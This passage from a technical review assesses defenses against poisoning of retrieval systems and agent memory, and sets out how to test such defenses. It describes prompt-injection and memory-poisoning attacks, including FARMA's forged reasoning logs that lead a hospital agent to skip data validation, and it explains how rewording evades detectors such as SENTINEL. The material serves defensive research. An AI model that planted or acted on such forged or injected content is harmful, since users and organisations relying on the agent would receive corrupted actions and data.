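For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 tie with documents 1, 2 and 5 as the largest consistent set, the system keeps 1, 2 and 3. A computer can check every possible set within milliseconds when there are 20 documents or fewer. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues sample small groups of documents, favoring reliable ones, and look for the largest consistent set of groups.

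They also prove a guarantee. Let k be the number of retrieved documents and m the number of honest ones. The theorem requires that

- the attacker controls at most one fifth of the k documents;
- the inference model reports a false contradiction between two honest answers with probability below μ / m;
- it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a malicious one with probability below ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em).

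Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a small positive constant. Under these conditions, the probability that the chosen set contains no malicious document is at least 1 − e^(−O(k)) once k, the number of retrieved documents, is large enough. The risk of choosing a malicious document therefore shrinks exponentially as the system retrieves more documents.

With ten documents, two of them malicious, and μ = 0.4, the theorem requires the inference model to keep false contradictions below 5% and missed ones below about 17%. The model that Shen and colleagues used is wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but their results give no reason to think the model meets the limits. The limit on false contradictions also tightens as the list grows, to 1% with 40 honest documents among 50,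 so the conditions are hardest to satisfy on the long lists to which the theorem applies.

A second result is that if the inference model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious, the chosen set contains all the honest documents and no malicious ones. Both results assume that honest documents answer the question. If only the attacker's page gives a supplier's account number, no other answer contradicts it.

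The measured results are good when the attacker controls one document in ten. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results when that document contained an injected instruction. Biographies are scored out of 100 for quality.

| | No attack | Attack in the top-ranked document | Attack in the lowest-ranked document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
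| Biographies, no defense | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ReliabilityRAG with more poisoned documents, so that three or five of the ten repeated the same false answer. Each table cell gives the range of attack success rates across three sets of questions.

| Model and defense | Three of ten poisoned | Five of ten poisoned |
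|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defense | 22–32% | 23–40% |
| GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG | 14–20% | 37–46% |
| Llama 2 13B, no defense | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| Llama 2 13B, ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |

Both settings exceed the theorem's one-fifth limit. ReliabilityRAG still helped with three poisoned documents. With five, GPT-4o did worse with the defense than without it on two of the three question sets, probably because the poisoned documents sometimes formed the largest consistent set, so the defense removed the clean documents and left GPT-4o with only poisoned ones. Jiao and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, so the exact figures need confirmation, but a majority rule should be expected to fail at about this point.

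*SMSR* combines signed writes with majority voting. The signatures stopped every attempt to insert an unsigned entry. To handle poisoned entries with valid signatures, the system answers five times, each time from a random subset of the memory, and returns the majority answer. The paper derives a 10.4% upper bound on attack success for its test store and reports a measured rate of 8.0% in 450 trials. It calls this safely below the bound, but the 95% interval for the measured rate extends to 10.9%. Utility was 90% with signatures alone and 85% with voting added.

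The paper also describes the Consistent Minority Effect, a flaw in votes that compare answers as text strings. Honest answers vary in wording, which splits the vote, so a minority that always uses the same words can win. RA-RAG avoids this by grouping answers by meaning.

### Comparing lines of reasoning

*A-MemGuard* (ICML 2026) applies a consensus check to an agent's own memory. The agent works out what it would do based on each retrieved memory separately. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the defense then scores how far each line of reasoning diverges from the others and drops the memories that produced the outliers. It also saves each detected failure as a lesson in a separate store, which the agent consults before later actions. The A-MemGuard abstract reports that the defense cut attack success by over 95% with little loss of utility.

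Checking retrieved entries against one another suits records of past tasks. If an agent has handled 20 refund requests, most of the records should lead to the same steps, so a planted record that skips the manager's approval stands out.

Checking entries against one another works much less well for stored facts. Often only one entry holds a given fact, so there is nothing to compare it with. The benchmark *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one record. Two entries that give different playlist counts also lead to the same reasoning, which is to read the number and report it, so comparing that reasoning does not reveal the conflict.

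A majority can also be out of date. Just after a user moves, most entries will still give the old address. An attacker also needs only a few entries to form a majority about something the user has mentioned once. Karunanidhi planted three false entries for each question, which would be enough to outnumber the user's single entry.

### Forged records that support each other

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built an attack called FARMA that exploits this weakness by forging the agent's records of its own reasoning. The attacker plants a few entries that falsely record a safety check as already done, then adds more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. A hospital agent that retrieves these entries may import patient data without validating it, because the validation is recorded as complete. As the forgeries accumulate, they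 become the consensus, so a genuine record would be the outlier.

The table shows attack success rates. The hospital agent's results were the same with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The other two agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | No defense | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

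A more expensive version of A-MemGuard that uses a language model as judge also failed in every hospital trial. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the other two agents resisted better because they had competing evidence, such as search results or product listings, when they made their decisions.

The test put A-MemGuard at a disadvantage. The comparison run without an attack used an empty memory, and the attacked run also seems to have started with one. If so, there were no genuine records to contradict the forgeries, and no consensus check could have worked. An agent with hundreds of genuine records would be harder to fool, although the attacker could respond by writing more forgeries.

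The attacker could also write directly to memory and mark each forged entry as the agent's own verified work. A monitor like Louck's, which labels each entry by the channel it came through, would have recorded that the forged entries did not come from the agent.

SENTINEL, the defense proposed in the same paper, looks for signs of forgery in each entry instead of comparing entries. It has four simple filters and a fifth component, the Reasoning Guard, which does nearly all the work. In the hospital test with GPT-4o-mini, removing the Reasoning Guard raised attack success from 0% to 100%, while removing any one of the other layers changed nothing. The Reasoning Guard gives each entry a score from 0 to 1 on five signals, averages them, and rejects the entry if the average is above 0.5. The signals are:

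- text from an outside source that reads like the agent's own log;
- a claim to follow more earlier runs than the store contains;
- a high density of phrases typical of forged logs;
- a claim of perfect results over a long history;
- an opening typical of forged logs.

SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless reasoning records, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. Its success against FARMA is weaker evidence, because Karamchandani and colleagues compiled its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates.

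The scoring rule is also easy to evade. It rejects an entry only if the entry scores above 2.5 out of 5, and an initial FARMA entry triggers only three of the signals, so removing one of them is enough to avoid rejection. The signal that counts earlier runs can miss FARMA's later entries. These cite the number of forgeries already in the store, so if those forgeries got in, the claim is accurate and the signal isn't triggered.

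Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL gave no significant protection when someone who knew SENTINEL's patterns reworded FARMA. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) confirmed this a month later. A language model given only the list of signals reworded the forgeries, and the attack then succeeded as often as it did with no defense, on every model tested. With capable models, this took only one attempt.

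That paper proposes checking whether the agent actually did the work described in a memory. This is a better test than consensus or wording, because the platform can keep its own record of what the agent executed. The platform can use that record to confirm that a validation took place, but not to confirm a user's new address.

### Writers and timing

Deshmukh and colleagues base their defense, MemShield, on the assumption that a coordinated attack leaves traces in the metadata even when every entry reads well. It has three tiers. A structural detector checks whether the retrieved entries share writers, arrived in a burst or came from the same context, and flags suspicious batches without calling a language model. Borderline batches go to a language-model judge with a split-conformal threshold, and batches that look clean pass through.

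Deshmukh and colleagues tested MemShield on 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, with 12 attacks. Median recall rose from 0.30 with the judge alone to 1.00 with MemShield, which also made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. The structural detector accounts for most of the improvement. With Llama 3.1 70B, for example, recall was 0.31 for the judge alone and at least 0.93 for the detector.

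The false positive rate stayed within a bound of

α + 1 / (N + 1) ≈ 0.082

where α is the target rate and N is the number of calibration items. A target of 5% with about 30 items would give this value. The bound would permit 82 false alarms in 1,000 harmless retrievals, which is a lot if attacks are rare, although the true rate may be well below it.

An attacker working slowly from one account would leave few of these traces. Suppose the attacker adds one false entry a month, each about a different subject and in a different conversation. The entries would not arrive in a burst or share a context. Writer overlap would appear only if the agent retrieved two of them together, and CorruptRAG showed that one poisoned text per question can be enough for an attack to succeed. Detection would then depend on the judge, whose median recall was 0.30. The MemShield abstract reports no result for a lone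 writer.

The signals would also be weaker in a personal assistant's memory, where nearly every entry comes from the user and entries normally share a writer. In a company, an employee who uploads a 200-page manual in one afternoon produces a burst of entries with the same writer and context, much as an attack would.

The detector also needs accurate metadata. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defense for groups of agents that share memory, likewise assumes that metadata is accurate, and states that its tests did not include forged records of writer or source. The FARMA attacker forged such records. Someone who could do the same against MemShield might make one writer's entries appear to come from ten different writers.

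### What agreement costs in lost documents

GuardRAG treats close agreement between documents as a warning sign. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by the similarity of their vectors. Each group of three or more then gets a suspicion score:

score = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) / average distance from the group's center

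GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. With five of ten documents poisoned, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 0% to 8% of the time against GuardRAG and 37% to 46% of the time against ReliabilityRAG. When the attacker used feedback from the defense to choose texts that were less alike, attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defense.

Honest documents can agree closely too. Jiao and colleagues measured the cost with no poison present.

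| Harmless documents retrieved | Share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 11.4% | 90% |
| Results with near-identical copies of correct passages | 27.2% | 90% |
| Results with paraphrases of correct passages | 35.6% | 72% |

Removing copies did no harm because one copy of each passage remained. Paraphrases were not caught in that step, but they formed a tight group and were then removed together, which eliminated much of the correct evidence. This could easily happen in practice, for example when ten newspapers rewrite the same agency report.

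*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that raises an alarm when the same few words strongly influence the model's answer in several documents. Harmless documents that agree with one another can also trigger it. Its false positive rate was 13% on ordinary harmless results and 39% on results in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, though the higher figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models.

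RAGuard, by contrast, looks for a single document with too much influence. (An unrelated defense in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) has the same name.) Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once from all five retrieved documents and once more with each document left out. Each document then gets the score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

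where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and ΔH is how much less uncertain the model becomes when the document is gone. The filter removes the document with the highest score. This takes six model calls per question instead of one.

No attack succeeded in the defended tests, but even without a defense, attacks had succeeded at most 10% of the time. Filtering also removed some correct documents, and it removed more when more of the collection was poisoned. With 10% of the collection poisoned, the correct document was among the five for 31.9% of questions before filtering and 31.4% afterward. With 30% poisoned, the share fell from 31.8% to 27.4%, so filtering lost about one in seven of the correct documents the retriever had found.

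Kumar and colleagues explain that RAGuard's filter can remove a harmless document containing a fact found nowhere else, because the answer changes without that document. They also expect the filter to miss several poisoned documents that support the same answer, since removing one leaves the others in place, but they have not yet measured this. GuardRAG is designed to detect such groups and ignores groups smaller than three, but it may also remove a harmless document when several others make the same claim.

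## Testing a trust-scoring defense

RAGuard let no attacks through, but the same attacks rarely worked without it, so the test showed little about the defense. An assessor can avoid this mistake by testing in five steps. The model, questions and retrieval settings should stay the same throughout, so that only the change made at each step can explain a different result.

| Step | What to run | What to record | False conclusion it prevents |
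|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No attack, no defense | Accuracy by type of question, and how much it varies between runs | The attack caused errors that the agent was already making |
| 2 | No attack, defense on | False positive rate, entries refused or dropped, accuracy | The defense keeps poison out, when in fact it keeps everything out |
| 3 | Attack, with the defense off and then on | Shares of poisoned entries stored, retrieved and acted on; utility retained | The defense stopped an attack that would have failed anyway |
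| 4 | Attack, with trust labels that match malice less and less closely | Accuracy and attack success at each level | The score detects malice, when in fact the labels gave the answer away |
| 5 | Attack by someone who knows the defense | Attack success by number of attempts | The defense is robust, when in fact it only recognizes old attacks |

### Clean accuracy

With no attack, Aegis answered 86.0% of the 500 LongMemEval questions correctly in Karunanidhi's test. LongMemEval reported 61% to 64% for GPT-4o reading the whole chat history and 87% to 92% when it was given only the relevant sessions. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the memory worked well before the attack. Accuracy ranged from 77% on questions that combine several sessions to 100% on questions about something the assistant had said in one session, so the average depends on the mix of questions.

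Repeating the clean run shows how much scores can differ by chance. On the 120 questions later used for the attack, two versions of Aegis scored 85.0% and 87.5%, a difference of three questions that was well within chance (p = 0.45). A three-question gain on a test of this size therefore does not show that a defense helps.

The grading method can matter more than the defense. Singh graded one set of answers to questions from LoCoMo, another long-term memory benchmark, in two ways. A language-model judge that accepted any wording with the right key facts gave 60.0%, and a strict measure of shared words gave 32.5%. Singh also cites an audit by Penfield Labs, which found that a judge used in other LoCoMo tests accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Such a judge could hide a poisoning attack by accepting the plausible wrong answers that the attacker wants the agent to give. An assessor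 should therefore test the judge on known wrong answers before the first run.

### Benign traffic

If the attacks come from one collection and the harmless text from another, a detector can score well by learning the difference in subject or layout. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing each web page that contains a prompt injection with the same page without it, for a total of 38,675 pairs. Most of the injections came from live websites.

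OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but on HTML pages it caught about 80% of the injections, compared with about 97% for GPT-6 Astra (both catch rates are calculated from the published scores). A small detector that the team had trained on other pages from the benchmark did better than either model.

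A false positive rate can vary greatly with the harmless text used in the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the ordinary requests in Karunanidhi's screening test, but between 67% and 71% of the clean pages in BrowseSafe++. The two teams probably used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Web pages also contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. The BrowseSafe++ result is more relevant to an agent that reads the web.

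The number of harmless items in a test limits how low a false positive rate it can establish. If a detector flags none of n harmless items, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

### Comparing two runs on the same questions

Suppose an assessor asks an agent 120 questions under attack, once without a defense and once with it. The counts below are invented.

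| | Right with defense | Wrong with defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without defense | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Wrong without defense | 18 | 66 | 84 |
| Total | 48 | 72 | 120 |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 40%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the rise, and it uses only the questions whose result changed. Here 18 improved and 6 got worse. If the defense made no difference, each of these 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of a split at least this uneven:

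p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

C(24, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 24. A result this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so the defense probably helped. If the assessor ignored the pairing and compared 36 out of 120 with 48 out of 120, p would be about 0.10 and the evidence would look weak. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that pairing reduces the error when the same questions tend to be hard for both systems.

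The table also shows that six answers were wrong only when the defense was on. The same two accuracies could have come from 40 improvements and 28 losses. In that case p would be about 0.18, and the defense would have made 28 of the 36 originally correct answers wrong. A report should therefore give the numbers of improvements and losses as well as the two accuracies.

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one poisoned entry are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so an assessor should analyze them as a group.

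### How memory size and retrieval count change the result

Before building their defense, Sunil and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the test settings. They ran the MINJA attack on an unprotected hospital-records agent, trying 50 versions of the malicious text. The agent's memory started either empty or with six legitimate entries, four about general health questions and two about the targeted patient. The table gives attack success rates.

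| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | About 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six ordinary entries in the agent's memory cut the attack's success on GPT-4o-mini by about 90%. A builder who tested the undefended agent with an empty memory and the defended agent with these six entries could attribute the whole drop to a filter that does nothing. Step 3 therefore needs an undefended run for every memory size and retrieval count.

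The size of the drop partly reflects how this agent searches its memory. It uses edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A malicious entry contains extra text, including a second patient's number, so it matches a clean question less closely than a legitimate entry about the same patient does. Sunil and colleagues say this is probably why planting four malicious entries instead of two made little difference. A retriever that compares meaning might rank the same entries quite differently.

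The runs that retrieved five or ten entries used four malicious entries, so the store held about ten entries in all. Retrieving ten gave the model nearly the whole store, so ranking no longer mattered. The 38% figure therefore shows how GPT-4o-mini behaves when it sees four malicious entries alongside six legitimate ones. It does not predict what would happen if an agent retrieved ten entries from a store of 10,000.

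PoisonedRAG succeeded with five malicious texts among 2.7 million, which weakens Sunil and colleagues' argument that a real hospital system would be very hard to attack this way because it has millions of records. Existing records might protect a patient with a long history well, but the memory may hold none about a patient admitted yesterday.

Every trial used the same pair of patients and the same question, about the length of a stay in intensive care. The 50 versions of the attack therefore show how much its wording matters, but they provide little evidence about other patients or questions. The number of trials is also unclear, because the exact figures include 6.67% and 52.94%, which 50 trials could not produce.

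### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built a wider test, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks of six kinds and 2,997 harmless cases, covering email, calendars, files, web pages and other everyday material. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The first column below gives the share of attacks that each agent stored, and the second gives the share of those stored entries that influenced a later session.

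| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for a user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Content aimed at the agent's summaries | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
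| Malicious step in a reusable skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two columns for each kind of attack gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. It averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The full attack worked about eight times as often on Hermes, though its storage rates were only about twice as high.

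Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. Hermes saves information more freely, and it puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the model starts a search. Ranking retrieved entries by trust wouldn't protect Hermes, because its entries reach the prompt without a search. A defense for Hermes has to act when the agent writes to memory or filter the saved memory before each session.

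The averages come from one model. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark gave the agent the malicious text directly, in a block labeled as untrusted outside data. A deployed agent would fetch the text itself and might not see such a label, so the rates could be higher.

Dash and colleagues then tested four defenses designed to stop prompt injection, including PIGuard (formerly called InjecGuard) and PromptArmor. PromptArmor used Llama 3.1 70B as its judge. "Openly worded" attacks contain signs such as a command to save something, while "disguised" attacks read like ordinary information.

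| Defense | Recall, all attacks | Recall, openly worded | Recall, disguised | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
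| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

All four missed most of the disguised attacks. This agrees with the results of Torres and colleagues for politely worded attacks.

Retraining on memory attacks raised PIGuard's recall on disguised attacks from 18% to 47%, a real gain, although false positives also rose. Dash and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from retraining and conclude that the weakness is structural, but their figures only partly support this. Comparing the original and retrained versions at the same false positive rate would show how much of the gain came from a better detector and how much from flagging more text. The retrained detectors may also have learned the benchmark's style, since one model wrote the attacks from templates.

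Nearly all the overall recall figures and false positive rates in this table are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests that the team ran the defenses on about 300 attacks and 300 harmless cases rather than the full benchmark. If so, PromptArmor's 1.0% false positive rate represents three false alarms, and its true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Loosening the link between labels and malice

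If the labels in a test perfectly predict which content is malicious, a defense can do well just by reading them. Karunanidhi's mixed corpora removed that correlation, and the four runs cost only $11.22 in model fees, so expense is a poor reason to skip this step.

An assessor can vary two things separately. The first is the share of answers found only in untrusted entries, which might go from none to 10%, 25% and 50%. This shows how much the defense reduces the agent's performance as more of the information it needs comes from outside. The second is the share of poisoned entries that carry a trusted label, as they would after laundering or a software fault. This shows how quickly protection disappears as more labels are wrong.

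The same method works for a score based on wording. Singh's Nous memory can weight each statement by how confident it sounds. The test had 60 short scenarios of five kinds, in which a fact changed or people disagreed about it. In four kinds, the true statements sounded confident and the false ones hesitant, and Nous was right every time. In the fifth kind, Singh reversed this, and Nous was wrong every time. A memory that kept the latest statement was right in 42% of the reversed cases. Singh knew that Nous would probably fail these cases, but including them makes the other results easier to interpret.

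It also helps to report each condition separately. Singh's 54% accuracy for true corrections sent through a low-rated channel was an average. Accuracy was 88% when few statements conflicted but only 21% when there were many false statements.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defense handles attacks written before the attacker has seen the defense. *PIArena* (2026) criticizes existing prompt-injection benchmarks for relying on fixed templates. Even a harder fixed set can make a defense's results much worse. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), most of the eight defenses tested matched their earlier results when the attacks were easy. On harder attacks, the defense with the best balance between the two kinds of error missed 35% of attacks and flagged 12% of clean inputs.

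Defenses usually protect much less when the attacker can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past most of 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the 12. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defenses.

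Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two detectors like those in trust-scoring systems, Meta's PromptGuard and Attention Tracker. Both failed against existing attacks in some settings and were largely ineffective against adaptive ones.

Revising injections also makes them more effective against agents. Chen and colleagues revised injections from BrowseSafe++ after each failed attempt. The injections originally worked on only a few percent of tasks, but after revision their success rate averaged 79% across agents and reached as high as 95%. These figures come from agents carrying out tasks, so they do not show how often a detector would miss the revised text.

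Detectors may still reduce the number of successful attacks, even if a persistent attacker eventually gets through. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, entrants could keep revising their messages, but the detectors blocked many attempts that had already caused the assistant to act.

Checks outside the model did best in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result may not apply to memory poisoning, because a program can detect a known secret much more easily than a false statement about someone's life.

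Most of these studies tested attacks that take effect immediately, and far fewer have tested an adaptive attacker against a trust score for memory. The closest result is for SENTINEL, which gave no protection once a model given its signals had reworded the forged records. An attacker who plants entries in a stranger's assistant may not find out whether they worked, so a test with unlimited feedback could overstate the danger. But anyone can install an open-source defense and test attacks on a private copy, so it is safer to assume that the attacker knows the rules and has had time to practice.

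The assessor should record what the attacker knew, what feedback they received and how many attempts they needed. A defense that fails on the second attempt is much weaker than one that fails on the five-hundredth. Source-based labels should be tested the same way, to find out whether the attacker can change them.

### A checklist for reading a claimed result

| Item | What to look for | Reason for doubt |
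|---|---|---|
| Benign set | The source and number of harmless items | The items look nothing like the agent's own traffic, or there are too few to support the claimed rate |
| Malicious share | The share of attacks in the test and in real use | The claim quotes precision from a test like MPBench, where about half the cases are attacks, for a system where attacks are rare |
| Models | The models used as agent, detector and grader, and their age | The runs with and without the defense used different models |
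| Memory size | The number of entries about the targeted subject, and how many the agent retrieves | The store was empty, or there was no undefended run at the same settings |
| Attacker knowledge | What the attacker knew about the defense, and the number of attempts allowed | All the attacks are older than the defense |
| Who ran the test | Whether anyone without a stake in the defense has repeated it | The defense's builders also wrote the attacks and chose the threshold |
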